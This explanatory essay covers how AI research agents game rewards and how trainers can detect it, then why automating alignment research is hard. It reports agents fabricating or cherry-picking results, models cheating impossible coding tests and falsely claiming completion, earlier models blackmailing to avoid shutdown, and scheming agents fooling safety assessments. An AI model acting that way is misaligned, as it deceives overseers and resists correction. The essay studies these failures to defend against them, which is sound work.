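A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent did find a real dataset. The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the study shows that penalizing dishonesty could leave an agent's main weaknesses uncorrected.

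### Error, carelessness or learned gaming?

A false number can come from a bug, carelessness, or a habit that earlier training rewarded. A reader can't tell which from the number alone, but several kinds of evidence can help.

One sign of gaming is that an agent's mistakes tend to favour it. If an agent carelessly copies numbers from the wrong runs, about half of the mistakes should make its result look worse. Chance alone would make 16 or more of 20 such mistakes favourable only about 0.6% of the time. Even that wouldn't prove gaming, because an agent may check disappointing numbers more carefully than pleasing ones. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent rechecked its statistics and found an error after a new result appeared to contradict its conclusion. It might not have rechecked them if the result had agreed.

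Another way to tell gaming from carelessness is to check whether the behaviour changes with the incentive. Agent Laboratory chose the first datasets on the list whether or not it saw earlier scores, which looks like carelessness. The AI Scientist-v2 moved towards easy datasets only when it could see which ones had high scores, which is closer to gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tests for gaming more directly by planting optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, so an agent that takes one had another way to finish.

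An agent's own statements can also be useful evidence of gaming, though not proof. *RIDAR* instructs its monitor to judge a run by the purpose the agent stated when starting it. Creating fake data to check that code works is good practice, but if the agent later reports the output as a finding, its earlier statement shows that the run was only a test. In InnovationEval, transcripts showed that the agents knew they were selecting runs.

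Showing that an agent learned to game a reward requires comparing its behaviour before and after training on that reward, which none of the agent studies in this section did. Wen and colleagues' agents searched for higher scores, but their weights didn't change. Chen and colleagues only hypothesise that Claude Code had learned to prefer complete-looking output. *PaperGym*'s model began writing longer answers during training on the rubric, which is better evidence of learning.

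Training can also reinforce accidental mistakes. If an agent mistakenly leaves placeholder numbers in a paper and the paper scores well, the update makes the agent more likely to do it again. Trainers therefore have to catch errors that raise the reward, even when nobody suspects gaming.

### What the defences can catch

Held-out tests, complete logs and independent reruns each expose different problems.

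| Behaviour | Entirely new test data | Complete logs and code | Independent rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated results | Exposed if the trainer runs the test | The number has no source | Usually exposed |
| Favourable runs | The advantage shrinks | The abandoned runs are visible | The advantage shrinks |
| Exploited metric | Exposed unless the new data share the quirk | Visible to an auditor who recognises the trick | The trick works again |
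| Overclaiming | Exposed if the claim should hold for the new data | Requires judging the evidence | Usually missed |

New test data needs to differ from the old in more than difficulty. Wen and colleagues included harder or different test questions from the start, but some shortcuts in mathematics and coding worked on those too. The new data also needs to stay out of the reward, because if a trainer uses the held-out score to update the agent, the agent begins to optimise for it and the trainer needs another dataset for the final check.

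Logs are particularly useful for finding discarded runs. Luo and colleagues had a language model check AI-generated projects for four kinds of flaw. Half of the projects contained the flaw it was checking for. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites later figures from the same research, 53.7% and 81.5%.

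In the original test, the auditor with full access caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 10% of an agent's projects were flawed, only about 22% of the flagged projects would be flawed. Some hacks are also hard to recognise. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes general hacks, such as inventing a results file, from task-specific ones, which an auditor can recognise only by knowing what real progress on that task looks like.

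Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking a number only by searching for it in the agent's files would accept 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers. Their own program also checks whether the surrounding text describes the right experiment. It certified only 85 claims, 23% of those they evaluated, and 78 of the 85 were correct. Most of the uncertified claims also had a valid source, so a trainer who penalised every uncertified number would mostly punish honest reporting.

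Independent reruns can reveal differences between a paper and its code. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a rerun that showed a paper's stated setting didn't appear in its released code. It also warns that passing such tests doesn't certify a claim.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that because an agent is a program, a trainer can also reset it and repeat its whole analysis on altered data. In the restating study, the trainer could shuffle which answers came from which condition, so that no wording had a real effect. If the agent tried 20 wordings and reported the best, it would still find a "significant" effect in about 64% of the repeats, as calculated earlier. That rate would measure how much the agent's search inflates the evidence, even if every individual test was correct.

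Reruns are expensive at the scale of training. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 per paper. At that price, rerunning every output once in the modest training run described earlier would cost $4.6 million. Checking a random 1% would cost about $46,000 but wouldn't deter fabrication under GRPO. Suppose a fabricated result gets an advantage of +1 when nobody checks it. One output in a group of eight can't get an advantage below −2.65, however large the penalty for being caught, because GRPO divides by a standard deviation that grows with the penalty.

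With 1% of outputs checked, fabrication would still have an average advantage of +0.96. To make the average negative, the trainer would need to check more than 27% of outputs, which would cost about $1.3 million. Removing the division would let a large penalty have its full effect, but the few updates that included such a penalty could be large enough to destabilise training.

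## Is it better to reward the process than the result?

When a better result earns a higher reward, an agent can raise its reward through fabrication or a lucky run. A trainer can weaken that incentive by rewarding how the agent worked. Rewarding the final result is called outcome supervision, and rewarding the steps that led to it is called process supervision.

Even honest results depend partly on luck. Suppose a careful agent's ideas work 30% of the time and a careless agent's ideas work 20% of the time. If each runs one study, there is a 24% chance that only the careful agent succeeds and a 14% chance that only the careless one does. In the other 62% of cases, both succeed or both fail. Someone who read their plans and code might be able to tell them apart without waiting for the results.

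### Judging work before the results arrive

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case for rewarding process in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They argue that tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions provide too little outcome data to train on. People already trust some work because of its process. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and parts well, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. An AI system could divide a literature review into short tasks that a person can check, such as deciding whether a study was a randomised trial.

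Supporters of rewarding the process argue that a capable enough system will eventually game any outcome measure. If people understand and judge each step, the system has less to gain from gaming the outcome.

The main argument against rewarding the process is that people may not know which steps lead to discoveries. Wen and colleagues report that the agents in their weak-to-strong project succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which they call "alien", trained the strong model on the half of the examples whose labels best fitted its own internal representation of the data. It recovered 75% of the performance gap, far more than any method that people had tuned. A supervisor who rewarded only steps that looked promising might have discouraged this method.

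The same project also shows why the process is worth examining. A search that keeps or drops ideas by their final score could abandon a good direction because of one bad training setting. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault and try again.

### What happened in mathematics

The first experiments used school mathematics, where a program can check the answer and people can check the steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model only on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate full solutions written by people. They measured how often each model gave a wrong answer and how often it reached a right answer through faulty reasoning.

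| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, reward model picks from 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full human solutions, reward model picks from 96 attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training gave similar answers but different reasoning. In one case, a model trained on final answers correctly worked out how many face masks someone uses every two days, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day". The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

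In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues found that process supervision improved the answers too. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, trained a reward model to predict them, and used it to choose the best of many attempts at each problem. The chosen answers were right on 78.2% of a set of harder mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, they were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

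Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result mostly to scale, since Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. But they tested only how well a reward model chooses between finished solutions, and did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote them.

Later training mostly rewarded results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* that GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, regardless of how much each part contributed to the result. Rewarding results works well when a program can check the answer, and it doesn't require labels for individual steps.

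Mathematics is also unusually well suited to rewarding results. Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with the step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels (77%). They suggest that recognising a correct step was easier than working out the answer. A faulty step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so the two kinds of label mostly agree. In research, a faulty step such as leaving out a control can make the result look better, so a reward model trained on results could learn to reward it.

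### Accepting a study before its results exist

Scientists have tried a version of process supervision on their own work. Preregistration lets readers compare a finished study with the plan its researchers filed beforehand. For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method first, then promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The psychologist Chris Chambers writes on the Center for Open Science's page about the format that authors' incentives change "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one."

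Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard studies. Of the standard studies, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias or fewer false positives "a plausible factor" in the difference. But researchers chose the format themselves and may have used registered reports more often for hypotheses they doubted, such as disputed findings they wanted to replicate.

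Differences in the hypotheses tested are unlikely to explain the whole gap. With 80% power, a researcher who tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time, well short of 96%. Bias could explain the whole gap only if it were severe. If standard studies also got positive results 44% of the time and every positive study was published, journals would have to publish only about one in 30 of the negative ones to reach 96%. The filtering could be less extreme if researchers also tried several analyses and reported the best. The real explanation is probably a mixture, but we can't work out the proportions from these two percentages.

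The comparison suggests that people report more negative results when publication doesn't depend on the outcome, which is encouraging for a trainer. It doesn't show that researchers ask better questions in registered reports.

### Paying an agent for each step of an analysis

Xu and colleagues built a system, SciDisco, that rewards individual steps of a data analysis. To create a task, a language model proposes a hypothesis about an open dataset. A program then runs a reference analysis and keeps the task only if that analysis works. A hidden graph records the required steps and which ones must come before others. These steps include inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking its assumptions. The agent sees only the hypothesis and the data.

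After each turn, a verifier checks the agent's code and output. The agent gets credit if the turn completes exactly one currently available step. Each of the N required steps earns 1/(N + 1) credit, as does the final submission, which the verifier accepts only after the agent has completed every step.

Suppose the graph for the restating study has four steps: inspect the answers, calculate the error rate in all three conditions, compare restating with the unrelated passage, and check whether a few odd problems account for the result. The agent earns a reward of 0.2 for each step and another 0.2 for submitting a conclusion. An agent that ignores the unrelated passage can earn 0.2 for inspecting the answers, but it can't complete the next step or submit a conclusion.

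Xu and colleagues then compare eight attempts at the same task turn by turn. If six of the eight complete a step on their third turn, the average reward for that turn is 0.15. Those six attempts get an advantage of +0.05, and the other two get −0.15. The update therefore changes the agent's behavior on that turn without rewarding or penalizing the whole attempt.

They started from Qwen3-14B, which succeeded on 32.4% of tasks in a data-science benchmark. Imitating verified examples raised this to 46.8%. Adding ordinary GRPO raised it to 49.5%, while adding the step rewards raised it to 56.3%. The gain didn't extend to every kind of analysis. On a benchmark of business data, SciDisco scored 17.8%, below the 38.9% of a smaller model that other researchers had trained for data analysis.

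The hidden graph also limits what the agent can learn. It requires an existing valid analysis, and a better analysis that skips a required step gets less reward. The verifier rejects a turn that combines several analyses, and a turn spent exploring gets a negative advantage if other attempts used theirs to make progress. Ten domain experts reviewed the design of the steps, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that completing the steps is still a proxy for scientific quality.

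### Checking the steps without a hidden graph

Most research has no reference analysis, so a trainer needs a model that can judge steps it hasn't seen before. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested reward models built to judge reasoning steps and found that the models made two common mistakes on data analysis. The models missed errors that didn't crash the program, such as a map that lacked a zone the agent claimed to have drawn. They also gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as trying a column name that turned out not to exist.

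Qiu and colleagues trained a grader, DataPRM, to run code and inspect the data before scoring each step. It gives 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for a correctable mistake, and 0 for an error that ruins the analysis. When DataPRM chose the best of 16 attempts at each business-data task, it was right 40.9% of the time. Taking the most common answer was right 38.0% of the time, and the largest mathematics grader, with 18 times as many weights as DataPRM, was right 29.1% of the time. Much of the benefit of step grading therefore depends on using a grader suited to the task.

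Other systems check whether the final claims match the work. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of machine-learning papers. Claude Sonnet 5 acts as the auditor and traces every reported number to the run that produced it. A number copied from the paper or typed into the code reduces the score to zero. Human graders scored the same 396 runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and the auditor's verdicts on which findings the agents had reproduced matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. That agreement is high enough to be useful, but the auditor would still give many outputs the wrong reward over a long training run.

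Better records make such checks easier. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that specifies the implementation, comparisons and files required at each stage of a project. In an audit of three research areas, 3.6% to 16.7% of its claims either didn't match the evidence or couldn't be verified. Three other systems did worse, mostly because more of their claims couldn't be verified. The result is therefore stronger evidence that XCIENTIST keeps good records than that it makes fewer false claims. Luo and colleagues also recommend that journals require the full logs and code of AI-run research to make it easier to check.

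### Steps performed for the grader

An agent can also take steps just because they earn reward. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trains a model to develop ideas over several steps, each scored from −1 to 1. To discourage very short attempts, it counts every missing step as −1. Suppose the limit is five steps and an agent takes three useful ones that score 0.4 each and then stops. Its reward is (1.2 − 2)/5 = −0.16. Adding two poor steps that score −0.5 each would raise the reward to 0.04.

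Averaging step scores has a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues based half of the training reward on the final answer and half on the average step score. An agent with a right answer, nine sound steps and one ruinous error would earn 0.95. Adding ten trivial but sound steps would raise that to 0.975 without fixing the error. The mixed reward still produced better results than rewarding answers alone, and the model's outputs stayed more varied during training. SciDisco avoids padding by giving no reward for repeated or unnecessary steps.

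Graders may also give familiar methods higher scores. The reward models in Qiu and colleagues' test wrongly scored ordinary trial and error as failure, and a grader trained on standard analyses could do the same with an unusual method. A model trained against that grader would learn to add the expected robustness check even when it couldn't change the conclusion.

Rewarding an agent's written reasoning could encourage useful thinking, but it carries another risk because it also gives the agent an incentive to write whatever the grader favors. *COGTRL* (2026) scores both a proposed method and the reasoning that precedes it, then multiplies the method's score by a factor that rises with the reasoning score. If the factor's midpoint is 0.5, the same method receives about 65% more reward with the highest possible reasoning score than with the lowest.

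Suppose an agent in the restating study writes, "I tried 20 wordings and will report the best." A grader should give that reasoning a low score. Training on that score would make the agent less likely to write the sentence, but the agent could keep reporting the best of its wordings without saying so. Uesato and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent what happens inside the model. A trainer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence of gaming therefore has a good reason to leave it out of the reward and score the code and logs instead.

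### Fixing the plan and grading the report

Process and outcome rewards can be combined. *AREX* (2026), which trains agents to answer research questions, gives a bonus for important steps only when the final result is valid. An agent can't earn the bonus for a failed attempt that looks diligent, but the bonus still depends on the result.

A different combination, modeled on registered reports, has a grader score the plan before the experiment, possibly using a rubric, and an auditor later check only whether the report is honest. The reward is the plan score if the report is honest and 0 otherwise.

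In the restating study, the agent plans to test all three conditions on 1,000 problems each. It also commits to credit the act of restating only if restating produces at least 40 fewer errors than the unrelated passage, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The grader gives this plan 0.8 and would give 0.4 to a plan without the unrelated passage. The trainer locks the plan, and the three conditions produce 300, 240 and 250 errors.

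| Plan | Report | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditions | Gives all the results and concludes that extra text helps | 0.8 |
| Three conditions | Gives all the results but concludes that restating itself helps | 0 |
| Three conditions | Leaves out the unrelated passage | 0 |
| Two conditions | Gives both results and notes that any extra text might have helped | 0.4 |

If the unrelated passage had left 290 errors, the agent could have attributed the effect to restating and still earned 0.8. Because either result earns the same score, the agent gains nothing by inventing a better one.

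The agent might still invent results if its code fails, as earlier agents did. If an honest report of failure earned nothing, the agent could only earn a reward by fabricating results. If it earned the plan's full score, the agent could propose ambitious studies that it had no chance of finishing. Half the plan's score is a reasonable compromise. An ambitious plan with a score of 0.9 and a 30% chance of working would then earn 0.59 on average, while a plan with a score of 0.7 and a 95% chance would earn 0.68.

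The agent also needs room to explore, since fixed workflows made Wen and colleagues' agents worse. It could run small pilot studies freely, then commit to a plan for a final test on new problems. The trainer can enforce this by withholding those problems until the agent files its plan, which a journal usually can't do with human researchers. The agent could report anything unexpected in the final test as a lead for another study, but not as a confirmed finding.

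The scheme still depends on how well the grader can recognise a good plan. If all eight agents in a GRPO group submit equally good plans and report honestly, they get the same reward, even if one of them discovers something important. In such cases, Stuhlmüller and Byun suggest letting people choose the options that look good in advance, then using predicted long-term results to decide between them. A trainer could similarly add a bonus of 0.05 for a positive finding. An agent with a plan score of 0.8 would then get 0.85 for a fake finding that the auditor missed and nothing for one it caught. Faking would raise the agent's average reward only if the auditor missed more than 94% of fakes.

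## Why is alignment research an especially hard case?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Trainers can score parts of it like other machine-learning research. For example, the agents in the weak-to-strong project worked to improve a single score. But nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a more capable system will behave well once people rely on it, which is the conclusion that matters most.

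In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each generation of agents helps people produce an overall safety assessment of the next one. This assessment is an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

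Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if none of the research agents is scheming. They consider this worse than failing to find a solution, because people would at least know about that failure.

### How an honest agent could mislead people

Alignment is hard to measure directly. Researchers can't give a powerful agent the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they study stand-ins. These include honesty tests, experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

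Someone then has to judge what the stand-in shows about the real agent. If a model lies in only 1% of test conversations, it may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. Few people could write down rules for doing this, but people rarely get it wrong. Scientific judgment can be less reliable, as when nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

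Training on human approval can then concentrate an agent's errors where reviewers miss them. Suppose 100 papers contain 20 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 80%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. The reviewers catch 18 errors and miss 22. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 4 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. The reviewers now catch 5 and miss 17. Caught errors have fallen by 72% and missed errors by only 23%, so the papers seem to have improved much more than they have.

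Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test could learn what the test is for. They cite evidence that current models mislead people when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Evaluators caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors go undetected.

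In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether, for example, after an 1887 experiment failed to detect it and Einstein published his theory of special relativity in 1905. In alignment research, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous agent, and by the time anyone found the mistake, it might be too late to correct it.

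This last premise is weaker for today's models, whose mistakes people can usually survive and fix. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of some earlier models that would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He reports that Anthropic added targeted training data, and this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But he also describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

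### Ten studies and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how such agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe agent passes every study, while an unsafe one passes each study a third of the time, so each pass favours safety by 3 to 1. If the studies are independent, ten passes favour safety by 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, leaving about a 0.002% chance that the agent is unsafe.

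Now suppose the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and that an unsafe agent would then pass all ten studies regardless. An unsafe agent's chance of passing all ten is

0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

A safe agent is certain to pass, so the remaining risk is 0.10/(1 + 0.10), or about 9%.

| Studies passed | Risk if independent | Risk if a shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false | Risk if that chance is 1% |
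|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 9.1% | 1.0% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind do almost nothing to lower the risk. This is a problem because AI agents are best at producing many studies quickly. One further study that favours safety by 3 to 1 without relying on the assumption those studies share would lower the risk from 9.1% to 3.2%. Testing the assumption would also help. Rewarding agents for each favourable study would give them no reason to do either.

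The calculation is easy because it specifies the assumption and its chance of being false. In practice, an assessor who hadn't noticed the assumption would report a risk of 0.002%. Checking pairs of papers for common weaknesses might not reveal the assumption, since Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. The links can also change, so if a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that ruled this out could fail together.

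AI reviewers could add to the problem. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges from seven families whose votes were equivalent to about two independent votes, because the judges made many of the same errors. If each vote favoured safety by 3 to 1, nine independent votes would leave a 0.005% risk, while two would leave a 10% risk.

### What replication, citations and review would certify

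Suppose a study trains a small model to report when it has broken a rule. In tests, the share of violations it reports rises from 40% to 90%, and the paper claims the method will keep future models honest.

A successful replication would show that the improvement probably wasn't a fluke, at least for similar models, but not that a more capable model would respond the same way. That model might recognise the test and confess only during it, or it might break rules in ways the test doesn't count. Repeating the study on the largest model available would be more informative, but the claim is about models that don't exist yet.

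Citations would show that other researchers found the method useful or worth discussing, but in a small field they may mostly show how many people share the paper's premises. Researchers who believe that honesty in tests predicts honesty elsewhere will tend to build on one another's work, while those who doubt it may work on something else. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that alignment is a young field with few experts, who disagree about which existing work is good. Citations may also come too late to help decide whether to deploy a model.

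Reviewers could check whether the paper is clear and includes the right comparisons and, if they have the code, whether the numbers are real. Even then, they miss a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a trial in which 522 human reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. It also describes AI agents that reviewed 72 student projects and reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. Whether we can learn anything about a future model from a small model's confessions is a question of interpretation.

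Reviewers are also unlikely to question a premise they all accept. If their premises differ, a paper's score depends on who reviews it. In TASTE, safety researchers agreed on proposals barely more often than they would have by chance. A paper could therefore replicate, attract citations and pass review without anyone testing its central claim about future models.

### Agents that fixed ten measurable failures

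The best evidence that agents can still do useful alignment research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the problem out of a small open model.

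Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by excelling on one and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

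For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another model invents new scenarios. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so the variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered.

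Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was unfair. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

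Every winning method made the model worse at following detailed instructions, and for half of the failures the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass the check on general abilities, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

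In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in alignment audits, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is closer to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which a weaker agent helps align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result needs an independent check.

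These results are good evidence that agents can do some alignment research. They don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because people had already made the hardest judgments. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, decided which benchmarks represented them and inspected examples from each benchmark by hand. The agents only had to raise the scores. A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

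### Is checking research easier than doing it?

Leike's influential *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI, argues that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. A spectator can see who is winning a football match without being able to play, and a customer can compare two phones without being able to build one. If the same is true of alignment research, agents could produce most of it while people concentrate on checking it.

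For research, he cites the NeurIPS experiments. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet the two committees agreed on 77% of decisions, compared with about 65% expected by chance. He also cites 94% agreement on papers chosen for talks or spotlights, but that figure seems to count the many papers that neither committee chose. Random choices would have agreed about as often. Reviewers do recognise some quality with little effort, but these figures overstate how well they judge it.

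Kirgis and colleagues see more recent support in the AI reviews that rejected their agents' papers, although both papers were weak.

Leike's stronger argument is that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research also contains undetected errors, but they claim that agents trained for approval will make more errors and that these will be harder to find.

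Leike also recognises exceptions to his principle. Signing your own name is easier than detecting a forgery, and work designed to mislead is harder to check than ordinary work. He leaves open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback. It may be easy to see whether a program works by running it, but much harder if running it is dangerous.

Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between feedback that is direct and feedback that is safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but could kill them, while testing it in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect in people. Research that makes AI more capable has feedback that is reasonably direct and safe, because a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores or profits. Alignment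 may have no such feedback, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and try again.

Griffin considers it an open question whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both safe and direct enough. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks are an attempt to provide such tasks. They are safe, but how directly they measure the behaviour of future models is a matter of judgment.

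Carlsmith's essay helps identify where that judgment is hardest. He distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader could judge a physics textbook by checking its claims or by learning who wrote it and how they reviewed it. For AI research, process-focused evaluation is broader than rewarding the steps of one project, because it includes studying how the agent behaves elsewhere and what its internal activity reveals about its motives.

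The two kinds of evaluation depend on each other. A detailed, consistent alibi is evidence of innocence only if the suspect couldn't have invented it. Similarly, a flawless safety argument is less reassuring if the agent that wrote it could have argued just as flawlessly for the opposite conclusion.

Carlsmith also divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a metric. Some resembles ordinary science, in which experiments and mathematics constrain the conclusions. The rest is conceptual, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental parts of alignment research and expects agents that can do this work to help test better ways of evaluating the conceptual parts.

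Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that combining diverse evidence into a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual. They differ mainly on how far people could get by making such judgments themselves while agents run the experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this could produce an agent as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because an agent makes many small judgments even in a routine experiment, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results. Errors in those judgments can carry over into the safety assessment.

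### Generalising from tasks that people can check

One way to train better judgment is to reward agents on tasks with reliable answers and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then asking it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The agent might learn what makes models behave dishonestly. But if the existing tests can't detect some kind of lie, the agent could predict their results perfectly without learning anything about that kind of lie.

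Evidence from outside alignment research suggests that such skills don't transfer automatically. The small model that learned to predict which idea would do better in language-processing research was much less accurate in other fields. Carlsmith proposes studying transfer step by step. A researcher could train an agent on easy physics problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the result to estimate how it would do on problems that nobody can check. This works only if nothing important changes at the last step. For example, the estimate could be wrong if the agent becomes able to tell when people can't check its answers.

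Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing transfer on completed research that the agent couldn't have seen in training. For example, a trainer with three candidate training tasks could train a copy of the agent on each, give every copy the early notes and data from a finished project, and compare each copy's conclusions with what researchers eventually found. Older models would be useful because more research has appeared since their training data ended.

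That would be a good way to reject training tasks that teach nothing useful, but it can't fully validate the tasks that pass, because completed projects with known answers are ones people managed to check. In his 2022 essay, Leike advises against relying mainly on generalisation. He compares this to "flying blind", since people who have stopped evaluating an agent's work can't tell when its judgment stops transferring.

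### Helping people judge what they can't judge alone

Scalable oversight is meant to improve evaluation by using AI to help people judge difficult work. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which answer is right. Other methods divide a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer more reliably.

Recent experiments on debate are encouraging but mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a weaker model can give a stronger one more accurate rewards after hearing a debate. It also cites earlier research on oversight in four games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability. In all four, oversight became less likely to succeed as the overseen system grew stronger.

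*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is especially relevant to shared assumptions because some of its judges began with a false general belief about the topic. It covers 100 specific questions about unfamiliar science and technology. The human judges could correct their judgments through debate, but the weaker AI judges did not. A trainer would want AI judges because human judges are slow. At ten minutes per debate, people would need about 85,000 hours to judge every output in the modest training run described earlier.

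Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using these methods for safety assessments. First, people still have to use judgment after dividing the question, for example to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model shows about a new agent. Dividing the question helps if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. Second, existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another, so a judge could assess all ten studies in the earlier example correctly and still wrongly report a risk of 0.002%.

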